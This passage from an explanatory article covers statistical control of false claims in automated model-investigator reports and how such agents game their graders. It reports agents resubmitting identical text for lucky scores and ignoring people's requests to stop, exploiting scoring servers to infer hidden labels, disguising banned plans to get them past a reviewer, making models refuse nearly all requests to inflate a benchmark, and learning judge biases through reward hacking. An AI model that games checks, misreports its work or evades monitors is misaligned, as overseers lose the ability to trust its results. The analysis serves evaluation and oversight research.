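where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that they choose in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 50. The evidence from successive batches of new queries can be multiplied, so two batches with an e-value of 5 each give 25. The investigator may look at the first result before deciding whether to run the second batch. With ordinary p-values, stopping or continuing in this way would produce extra false positives.

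Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, turned this into a selection rule called eBH. It ranks the e-values from largest to smallest and, like Benjamini-Hochberg, accepts everything down to the last one that meets its threshold:

threshold for rank k = (limit on the number of hypotheses) / (k × target rate)

Suppose an investigator may test up to 10 hypotheses, the target rate is 0.1, and the four largest e-values are 180, 60, 40 and 9. The first four thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, so the first three e-values pass and the fourth doesn't. The remaining e-values are at most 9 and the lowest threshold is 10, so none of them pass and the rule accepts three claims.

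To prove this, suppose the report ends up with R claims, the limit is K and the target rate is α. Each accepted claim has an e-value e of at least K / (αR), so 1/R is at most α × e / K. Each false claim in the report adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so it adds at most α × e / K. The e-value of a false claim has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K false claims, so the expected false discovery proportion is at most α. Expected values add up in the same way whether or not the claims are related, so eBH doesn't need independence.

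Adding eBH to the five investigators lowered their average false discovery rates to 2% or less on the text tasks and to 7–19% on the image tasks, against a target of 10%. Madras and colleagues suspect that the rates above 10% come partly from claims too vague to test properly.

On average, eBH reduced the number of true discoveries by 36%. Part of this loss occurred because the investigators had to use half of their queries for testing instead of searching. The rule is also conservative. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that eBH's false discovery rate is often much lower than the target, so it rejects true claims it could have safely accepted.

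For many readers, this is still a good trade. On the text tasks, the investigator agent originally reported an average of 7.5 behaviors, of which 4.0 passed the retest. With eBH, it reported 3.2, of which 3.0 passed, so the reader loses one true finding on average but avoids more than three doubtful ones.

### What DISCO changes

The investigator has to set the limit on the number of hypotheses before it starts, and a higher limit raises the thresholds that claims must meet. If the limit in the example had been 30 instead of 10, the first three thresholds would have been 300, 150 and 100. None of the claims would have passed, even if the investigator had tested only four hypotheses.

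Using the number of hypotheses actually tested makes the proof fail if that number depends on the results. An investigator could stop testing as soon as a false claim happened to get a high e-value, which would keep the number low just when a low number helps that claim pass.

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to avoid this. It works in rounds:

1. One part of the system, the selector, picks an existing hypothesis or proposes a new one.
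2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent fixes the statistical test, the baseline rate and the direction of the effect before it sees any responses.
3. A separate call to the model writes the queries without seeing any earlier results.
4. The agent runs the queries and multiplies the new e-value into the hypothesis's running total.
5. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis when its total reaches 50 or after three rounds, and abandons it early if the total falls below 0.99.

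When the query budget runs out, DISCO applies eBH using the actual number of hypotheses tested. The selector receives only the text of earlier hypotheses, how often DISCO has tested each one, and a rough label such as "moderate evidence", not the target's responses or the exact e-values. This limits how much chance results can affect the number of hypotheses.

DISCO guarantees that the expected share of false claims stays within a chosen level, under four assumptions. The stopping limits must be fixed in advance, and the selector must see only the rough labels. The p-values must be valid, with a known distribution for false claims. Finally, the response of the model being tested can't depend on earlier prompts or responses, so a model that remembers past conversations would break this assumption.

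The version of the guarantee used in the experiments also requires that no false hypothesis reaches the stopping value of 50. The team estimates that this holds about 97% of the time. If every report from the other 3% were entirely false, the overall false discovery rate could be about 13% instead of 10%.

In practice, DISCO did much better than that. On average, it found 7.1 behaviors per run that passed the retest on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks, with false discovery rates of 1% or less. A similar method with a fixed limit found 4.4 and 4.1. DISCO's averages combine the version described above with another that shows the selector the exact e-values and summaries of the responses, but usually has a weaker guarantee. On the text tasks, the version that hides this information found more confirmed behaviors, 8.9 compared with 5.3.

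It's less clear how much of this success comes from the new guarantee. Madras and colleagues also tried a simple rule that accepts a hypothesis once its e-value is high enough, without adjusting for the number of hypotheses. It found 7.9 confirmed behaviors on the text tasks and 5.9 on the image tasks, also with a false discovery rate of about 1%. Testing hypotheses properly seems to have mattered more than the adjustment. But in simulations where true behaviors were rare, the simple rule exceeded the target false discovery rate and DISCO didn't. An audit of a fairly well-behaved model may be closer to these simulations, since most hypotheses about serious misbehavior would be false.

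### From recipes and cats to sabotage

The recipe task is similar to testing some ordinary claims in a behavior report, such as the claim that a model gives shorter answers to beginners. An investigator can test these claims with a few dozen prompts and a script. For claims of this kind, the study is good evidence that untested reports contain many errors and that statistical control removes most of them.

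A confirmed claim can still mean less than it seems to. The investigators tested whether the French recipe was longer than the English one in more than 10% of pairs, because this was unusual for the target. A category of dishes could pass if the French recipe was longer in only 20% of pairs. "The model writes longer recipes for stews in French" would then count as a true discovery, although the English recipe was usually at least as long. The false discovery rate applies only to the tested statement, so the report has to include the 10% baseline in the claim.

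Claims about sabotage or deception are harder to test this way because they usually need a long simulated task instead of a single prompt, a judge instead of a script, and many more trials. Suppose a target sabotages 2 of 30 simulated tasks, and the investigator wants to show that the true rate is above 1%. The p-value is about 0.036, which gives an e-value of only 2.6 with κ = 0.5. If this were the only finding out of 10 hypotheses, it would need an e-value of 100. The investigator would have to get the same result in five separate batches, or 150 simulated tasks in total, but DISCO as configured in the study would have stopped after three batches.

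If the target recognizes the test and behaves differently, the retest will give the same misleading result, and the claim will count as a true discovery. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a behavior may not generalize beyond the way the investigator generated its prompts. None of their tasks involved a model with a reason to hide something, so DISCO's low rates don't show how well it would work on such a model.

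### Importance and coverage

The false discovery rate weights every claim equally. A report with 19 true remarks about formatting and one false accusation of sabotage has a false discovery proportion of 5%, even though the false claim is by far the most important.

Adding trivial claims can help a doubtful one pass. In the Benjamini-Hochberg example, a p-value of 0.04 in third place would have been too high, since the limit there is 0.03. If the investigator adds five obvious claims with tiny p-values, the doubtful claim moves to eighth place out of ten. Its limit rises to 0.04, so it passes without any new evidence.

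Overlapping claims also distort the rate. JANUS confirmed six error patterns in the table-lookup data, but five of them involved the difficulty of long chains of lookups. Repantis and colleagues treat these five as one common pattern. A simple count would include them as five discoveries, or as five errors if the shared explanation were wrong.

An investigator can also have a low false discovery rate without finding much. On the hedging task, uniform probing with eBH reported no behaviors in any run, so its false discovery rate was 0%. The investigator agent with eBH found an average of about six confirmed behaviors in the same target.

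## How investigators game graders, and the defenses

An investigator's score can rise in three ways without it learning anything more about the target model. It can cheat deliberately, by breaking a rule it knows about or hiding what it did. Its developer can train it on graders' scores, which teaches it to write what those graders like even if it never means to mislead. Or it can make many attempts and keep the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck.

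Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a model judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is a judge's consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length. Noise is the variation in a judge's grades when it grades the same text more than once. Training mostly exploits bias, because a model can only learn a preference that is consistent. Making many attempts exploits noise. An investigator that cheats deliberately can exploit either one, or bypass the judge by obtaining the answers.

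The measurements below come from agents doing other kinds of research and from models answering medical and science questions, not from graded characterization reports. They show what can go wrong, but not how often it would happen in an audit.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact published *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases of AI agents doing safety research. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of the metric. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and could read each other's work. A leaderboard ranked the submissions on a held-out metric. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

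The task closest to writing a characterization report was open-ended. Agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that "The AI-Safety community has been parasitised by Claude", meaning that researchers pick up Claude's opinions on AI safety by working with it. Model judges scored the post. The team hoped the agents would keep adding evidence, but the agents noticed almost immediately that the judges were noisy, since the same content got 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. They therefore resubmitted the same text repeatedly, hoping for a lucky score, and after a low one an agent called the process a "lottery". After about 150 submissions, the content had barely changed, and most of the edits were to wording or sentence order.

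The team tried to stop this in three ways:

- They left comments asking the agents to try new things. The agents made a slightly larger change to the phrasing, saw no improvement, and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed the weights in the score. The agents worked out that half of it now came from a model that debated the post, ran practice debates on models of their own, and decided that this part was noisy too.
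- They supplied a version of the post that the human researcher had been writing, as a new starting point. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly, and dropped it.

The team then reran the task for 16 hours instead of 6, with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Claude Fable 5, a different number of agents and no interventions. The agents again resubmitted identical text. In both runs they found the same main piece of evidence, the share of code changes that Claude wrote in Inspect, a framework for testing AI models. So the resubmission wasn't limited to one run or one model, although both runs used the same task.

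The task was also odd because it fixed the conclusion in advance. Arcadia's team acknowledges that this may have encouraged the gaming, since the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable, but the team hasn't tested this yet. The original prompt also told the agents to maximize the score, and they put that above people's later requests to stop. It's debatable whether the first resubmissions were cheating, but continuing after those requests is harder to excuse.

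In the second case, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest of a bundle when it saw only some of the items. The score was the model's accuracy on held-out data, as long as it stayed coherent. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work.

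The researcher had missed several problems. One agent had killed its own run to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and begun optimizing against the held-out one. A third had decided that the held-out metric was mostly noise and made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row. The team found these problems by copying an agent's conversation partway through the run and asking the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without competition. The third agent's copy said it was resubmitting in the hope of a lucky score, because the final ranking used its best score, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

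These agents did little damage to the result, but the team points out that subtle cheating is the kind it most needs to catch. The team suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. This bias can also make them miss good work. The researcher had entirely dismissed the rerun of the blog post task, but one agent in it restarted with a fresh context and began analyzing data from a research forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

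The third case went best. The agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off) that would survive further training, without harming the model's general abilities. Their submissions immediately reached the metric's maximum, so they could no longer raise their score. They then designed harder tests, improved their methods against those, and reached a correct and useful result. A rerun with one fewer agent went much the same way.

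Arcadia interprets this to mean that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they had no score left to raise. That is plausible, but this task was also easier to check than a blog post, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from one example. A metric that everyone can max out also gives a mediocre report the same score as an excellent one, so this result isn't a reason for graders to use such metrics. The researchers still had to verify the work themselves, which was difficult because the agents' descriptions had become almost unreadable jargon.

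### The best of 100 gradings

The resubmissions worked because the highest of many noisy scores is nearly always too high. Suppose a judge's scores for one report follow a bell curve around its true score, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 100 scores should then be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 points, above the true score.

| Independent gradings of the same report | Expected best score, compared with the true score |
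|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | +7.7 |
| 100 | +12.5 |
| 1,000 | +16.2 |

Most of the score inflation comes from an investigator's early submissions. Cutting submissions from 100 to 10 removes less than half of it, so a limit has to be very tight to do much good.

This also happens when the reports are all different. If a team grades 100 reports whose true quality also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner should score about 18 points above the average, and half of that lead will be luck. The winning report may be good, but the team can't use its score to judge how good.

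Averaging 25 gradings of every submission cuts the noise in each score to 1 point, so the best of 100 is only 2.5 points too high, but this takes 2,500 gradings. Picking the winner from single gradings and then grading it again takes only 101. The new score is as noisy as any other single score, but it isn't biased upward, as long as the team reports it whatever it turns out to be.

### Gaming a numeric metric

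A precise numeric metric prevents less of this than one might hope. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), had such a metric. The Anthropic study asked how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. It measured success by

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

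Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 70% has recovered 0.5 of the gap. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

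The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a score. They found several ways to exploit the setup that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent repeatedly picked the model with the luckiest random start and used it to train the next. Agents also inferred some hidden labels from changes in the score. On math problems they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on coding problems they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks.

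Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main result because these tricks worked less well on it than on the math and code data. But they acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents tune their methods to the test set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method recovered 0.94 when the researchers moved it to the math data, but only 0.47 on code. Most of the standard methods recovered only about 0.2, so the agents had found a real improvement.

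The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, but the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. This method had recovered 0.78 on the chat data. It was not the winning method, although The Decoder describes it that way. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get a strong enough signal from the production model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. The result suggests that the agents' methods may not transfer to production models, but it doesn't show that the 0.97 wasn't real.

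Testing on harder questions didn't always expose the tricks either. On math and code, methods that relied on quirks of the data also did well on the harder test problems, presumably because those had the same quirks. A confirmatory test of a characterization report could miss tricks for the same reason if its new prompts come from the same generator the investigator used.

### Vague claims and answer keys

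An investigator graded against a planted behavior can game the grader most easily by making a claim broad enough to fit many answer keys. "The model treats some users differently from others" could match a key about flattering Anthropic researchers, giving novices shorter answers, or writing worse code for one company's staff. Any-match scoring makes this tactic more attractive, and a judge told to ignore vague claims still has to decide which claims are vague.

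A grading team could check for vague claims by comparing each claim with the keys for other target models. In a suite of 14 behaviors, a claim that matches its own key and 4 of the 13 others is not strong evidence of a discovery. A team could also subtract points for wrong claims or use a scoring rule that rewards investigators for reporting their confidence honestly. The scoring rewards vague claims, but the cases above don't show whether investigators write them for this reason.

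### What rubric training teaches a model

The evidence on rubrics is much better because developers now use them to train models with reinforcement learning. A model answers a question, a judge scores the answer against a rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies checked the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit:

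exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, the share of new credit given for things that all three panel models marked as absent rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% and 19–28%. The panel can be wrong too, but these rates are more likely too low than too high, because a credit counted as valid if even one panel model dissented.

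The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited something that the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A characterization report could benefit from the same mistakes. For example, if a criterion is "states what the investigator compared the praise with and how many essays it used", a judge might pass a report that gives only the comparison.

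A better judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. The three panel models compared a model's answers before and after medical training with the stronger judge. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete (by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale) but less factually correct (by 0.85) and much less concise (by 2.91).

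The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, but the explanation makes sense, since it's easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. The rubric for the five-claim report has a similar imbalance, with a total weight of 16 on its positive criteria and 4 on its single penalty.

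In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence between the scores of a weaker training judge and a stronger judge. In their medical run, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

To counter this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. All answers to the same question are still graded on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Leaving out about half of the criteria reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. On medical questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. Random omission slows the gaming but doesn't stop it. It also does little about a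 trick that satisfies several criteria, so they tried dropping similar criteria together, which helped somewhat more.

Stopping training early can also help. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, so it couldn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. As long as this probability kept rising, the model was still learning to meet the rubric's requirements. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. A developer could use it when training an investigator, but it wouldn't help someone grading a finished report.

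### Persuading judges and experts

A model can also learn to raise its score from a judge in ways unrelated to the rubric. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting one of four preferences in a judge, which then gave a bonus for certain words, a particular format, blessing phrases or self-praise. They trained a small Qwen model with each preference on two kinds of task. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to earn the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

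On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8. Ordinary training raised the score to 47.4, but training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model discovered some preferences by step 68 of training and others only around step 478. It discovered them sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. If that holds for reports, an investigator would soon learn to use phrases like "after controlling for other explanations", because careful reports contain them. But the researchers planted these preferences and chose the size of the bonus, so we can't tell from the study how strong such biases are in ordinary judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that judges at the time weighted style more heavily than factuality and safety, though current ones may be better.

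The claim that investigators can learn to game human experts rests mostly on argument. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave the errors that people don't notice. An investigator trained on expert ratings might also learn to admit a few small limitations because this makes the rest of the report look careful. That is a guess, but a team could test it by adding such admissions to some copies of a report that contains false claims and checking whether experts find fewer of the false claims in those copies.

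### Easy claims and narrow tests

A confirmatory test is harder to game with appealing writing. But an investigator can still choose easy claims, and it may also be able to suggest test prompts on which its claims happen to hold.

A second Anthropic study shows that a high score on one benchmark may not carry over to similar ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop ways to train ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery, out of small models. The agents normally used scores on three to five benchmarks to guide their search. In one side experiment, they had only one benchmark, which measured whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. On two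 similar benchmarks that the agents hadn't used, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

A narrow test can also reward overreaction. When agents optimized a single benchmark of harmful requests, some got high scores by making the model refuse nearly everything. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a separate check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst cases, the model answered about 6% of harmless requests.

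An investigator could similarly game the grader by calling every oddity a serious fault, which is another reason to include benign target models, as the sabotage audit did.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the reward for doing well on only some benchmarks by combining the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. A grader could combine scores for accuracy, detail and importance in the same way, so that an investigator can't make up for false claims with good formatting.

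### Final tests that give no feedback

The main experiment in the August study used three separate kinds of test. The agents saw their scores on the first set of benchmarks and tried to raise them. They never saw the held-out benchmark, which the researchers used to choose among the leading methods. The last test was Petri, an automated audit that generates new scenarios, and the researchers didn't use its results to select anything.

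The held-out benchmark used to choose among methods needs to be separate from Petri. If researchers try ten methods on a held-out benchmark and report the highest score, luck inflates that score even though no agent ever saw the benchmark. The chosen methods also did better than the original models on almost every Petri comparison, so the agents had made real improvements.

Petri scores also give a rough idea of how much difference a high rank makes. On the deception scale, where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all of the measured benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, but this is weak evidence because the researchers tested only four methods for each problem.

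The agents' lead over human researchers also calls for some caution. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on, but it was selected from about 150 scored attempts, and the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

A final test stops being independent once people optimize for it. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time using the Petri score as its guide. The resulting score was 65%, close to the released model's 72%, but it may be inflated because the search optimized for it. Even in the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the audits of methods developed by another Claude model, and the two models may share blind spots.

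### Limits, outside tests and mid-run questions

In the April study, Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed the gaming only when the cap was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under more practical limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. A cap also can't stop an agent from practicing against a judge of its own, as Arcadia's agents did with their debates.

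Averaging gradings removes noise but not bias. It would have made Arcadia's resubmissions pointless, but the agents might then have looked for wording that the judges consistently liked.

Having someone else choose the tests prevents an investigator from picking only the easy ones. But whoever chooses them has to know which prompts matter, or a true claim can fail, as would have happened with the model that assumed its users were women. And another copy of the investigator will probably choose much the same tests as the investigator would.

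An investigator can also commit to its claims in writing before the results come in. In the August study, each agent had to write a short paper on its method before training began, and the system then froze the text. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper. This makes it harder for an agent to adapt its explanation to the outcome, but it doesn't show which of 150 frozen papers got a lucky score.

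After each run, another monitor searched the agents' full records for cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported result.

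The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. These agents often explained their intentions in their reasoning, and the researchers say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The rate could be much higher, and harder to measure, for an agent that tried hard to hide its cheating.

Mid-run questions are easy to add, and at Arcadia they exposed behavior that the researcher had missed. The agents' answers were surprisingly frank, but Arcadia's team warns against relying on them too heavily because an agent can lie. Asking an agent whether it would act differently without a competition is also a leading question, so it's safer to compare its answers with what it submitted.

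Such questions are probably least useful when the gaming comes from training. An investigator that has learned to write in a style judges prefer may have no plan to game the grader, and could truthfully answer that it is trying to write a good report.

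## Combining cheap and costly grades into one score

Most defenses against gaming rely on confirmatory tests or expert reviews, and few teams can afford to run them on every claim. At $400 per claim, the expert review described earlier would cost $200,000 for 500 claims. A model judge can grade all 500 for less than 1% of that, but it makes mistakes. The usual compromise is to have the judge grade every claim, run the costly check on a random sample, and use the results to correct for the judge's errors.

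Even an accurate judge needs correcting. If a judge is right about 90% of claims and its only mistakes are accepting false ones, it overstates the share of true claims by 10 points. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that accurate predictions don't guarantee valid conclusions.

A cheaper method is to skip the costly grades and subtract a suspected bias, such as a preference for length, from the judge's scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on three datasets. The correction helped on one, where length had little to do with quality. On the other two, the trusted ratings also favored longer texts, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. A team can't tell whether the correction will help or hurt without some costly grades.

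### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem with cheap medical tests. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, explains that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease, and gives an adjustment. For a model judge, the adjustment needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true claims it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of false claims it rejects. The judge's accepted claims are a mixture:

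accepted share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. The share of claims that are true is then (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. Out of 100 claims, the judge would accept 54 of the 60 true ones and 16 of the 40 false ones, which matches the 70 it accepted.

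*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to model judges and works out when the uncorrected score is too high or too low. In the example, the share of claims the judge accepts is too high when less than 80% of them are true, and too low when more than 80% are. The judge's errors also narrow the gap between investigators. If 20% of one investigator's claims are true and 100% of another's are, the judge accepts 50% and 90%, which cuts the gap from 80 percentage points to 40.

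The correction is unreliable when the denominator is small. In the example, dividing by 0.5 doubles any error in the accepted share. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so a 3-point error becomes a 30-point error. The formula can also give impossible answers, which are a useful warning. If the first judge accepted only 35% of claims, the estimated true share would be −10%. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, notes that such results aren't consistent with the assumed error rates.

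Estimates of how often a rare behavior occurs depend heavily on the grader's specificity, the share of true negatives it labels correctly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 labeled 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On a calibration set of pairs with known answers, it correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. If it labeled 5% of all pairs as similar, the share corrected for these error rates would be about 2%. If its specificity were 95%, the corrected share would be zero. The specificity estimate rests on only three mistakes, so an audit that counts rare behaviors this way needs a much larger set of known negatives.

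Small calibration sets are a problem for common findings too. If the team in the first example had estimated the judge's error rates from 30 true and 20 false claims, the 60% figure would have a margin of error of about 23 points. Checking 50 random claims from the batch and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 13 points. The correction would need about 200 calibration claims to match that, so it is worthwhile mainly if the same calibration set works for many investigators.

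### Error rates that don't carry over

Reusing error rates is only valid if the judge's verdict depends on whether a claim is true and not on who wrote it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered questions from a benchmark with known answers, and Mistral Large judged their answers. On biology questions, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen were:

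| Method | Gemma's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 |
| Judge without correction | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 |

The shared correction gave the wrong winner, and its 95% interval, from −49 to −19, excluded zero. The correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from −64 to +53. Prediction-powered inference, explained below, gave the right winner but overstated the lead.

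Fiedler recommends calculating the denominator separately for each model and treating a large difference as a warning. But a small difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On math questions, the models were almost tied and their denominators didn't clearly differ, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

The judge's error rates can also change for a single investigator if its developer trains it on the judge's scores. Suppose 60% of the investigator's claims are true both before and after training, but it learns to write false claims that the judge accepts, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The judge now accepts 54 of every 60 true claims and 32 of every 40 false ones, or 86% of all claims. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives an estimated true share of 92%, although the actual share is still 60%. A team should therefore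 measure the error rates again after any such training.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, measures the judge's mistakes on the batch of claims that the team wants to score. In its simplest form:

estimate = judge's average on all claims + average of (costly grade − judge's grade) on the sampled claims

Suppose the judge accepts 350 of 500 claims, or 0.70. The team tests a random 50 of the 500 and finds that the judge accepted nine false claims and rejected three true ones. The average correction is (3 − 9) / 50, or −0.12, so the estimated share of true claims is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

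*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, because the sample measures the bias. But the estimate doesn't correct mistakes in the costly grades. If experts wrongly approve a tenth of the claims, it counts those claims as true.

The judge's grades are most useful when the sample is unlucky. Suppose the judge accepted 70% of all 500 claims but 80% of the sampled ones. The sample probably contains too many good claims, and the formula lowers the estimate by 10 points to make up for this. With a mediocre judge, 10 points may be too much. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

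estimate = average costly grade + λ × (judge's average on all claims − judge's average on the sampled claims)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simple version. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the costly ones. In the example with 50 tests, suppose the judge accepted 35 of the sampled claims, the same 70% as in the whole batch. Its correlation with the tests is then about 0.5, and the best weight is about 0.54. All three methods give 58%, but their margins of error differ:

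| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 tests, no judge | 13.0 points |
| Simple correction | 12.5 points |
| Tuned correction | 11.2 points |

With the tuned correction, adding 500 judge grades makes 50 tests about as informative as 65 tests without a judge, which is a modest gain. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. The savings it found in practice were even smaller. A judge no more capable than the investigator is therefore unlikely to replace most of a team's testing.

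With very few tests, the tuned version can do worse than ignoring the judge, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate how good the judge has to be. For n tests and grades that follow a bell curve, tuning helps only if the correlation between the cheap and costly grades is above

1 / √(n − 2)

That is 0.14 for 50 tests and 0.58 for five. These numbers are rough, because yes/no grades don't follow a bell curve. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same tests to choose the weight and calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small. To avoid this, they choose the weight on one half of the tests, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

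If a team has new costly grades for each investigator, the tuned method is usually a better choice than error-rate correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two methods for model judges and found the tuned method more precise. Error-rate correction is still useful when the team can't test any of the new claims, but then the team also can't check whether the old error rates still apply.

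### Choosing which claims to test

The sample has to be random, since the correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the untested claims. Suppose the team tests only claims that the judge accepted, because those are the ones it might act on. About 26% turn out to be false. If the team subtracts that from the judge's average for the whole batch, it gets 44% instead of 58%, because the sample leaves out the true claims that the judge rejected.

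The team also has to draw the sample after the investigator has submitted its report. If the investigator had access to the sample beforehand, it could check those claims carefully and guess the rest. For the same reason, it shouldn't be able to revise or withdraw a claim after the draw.

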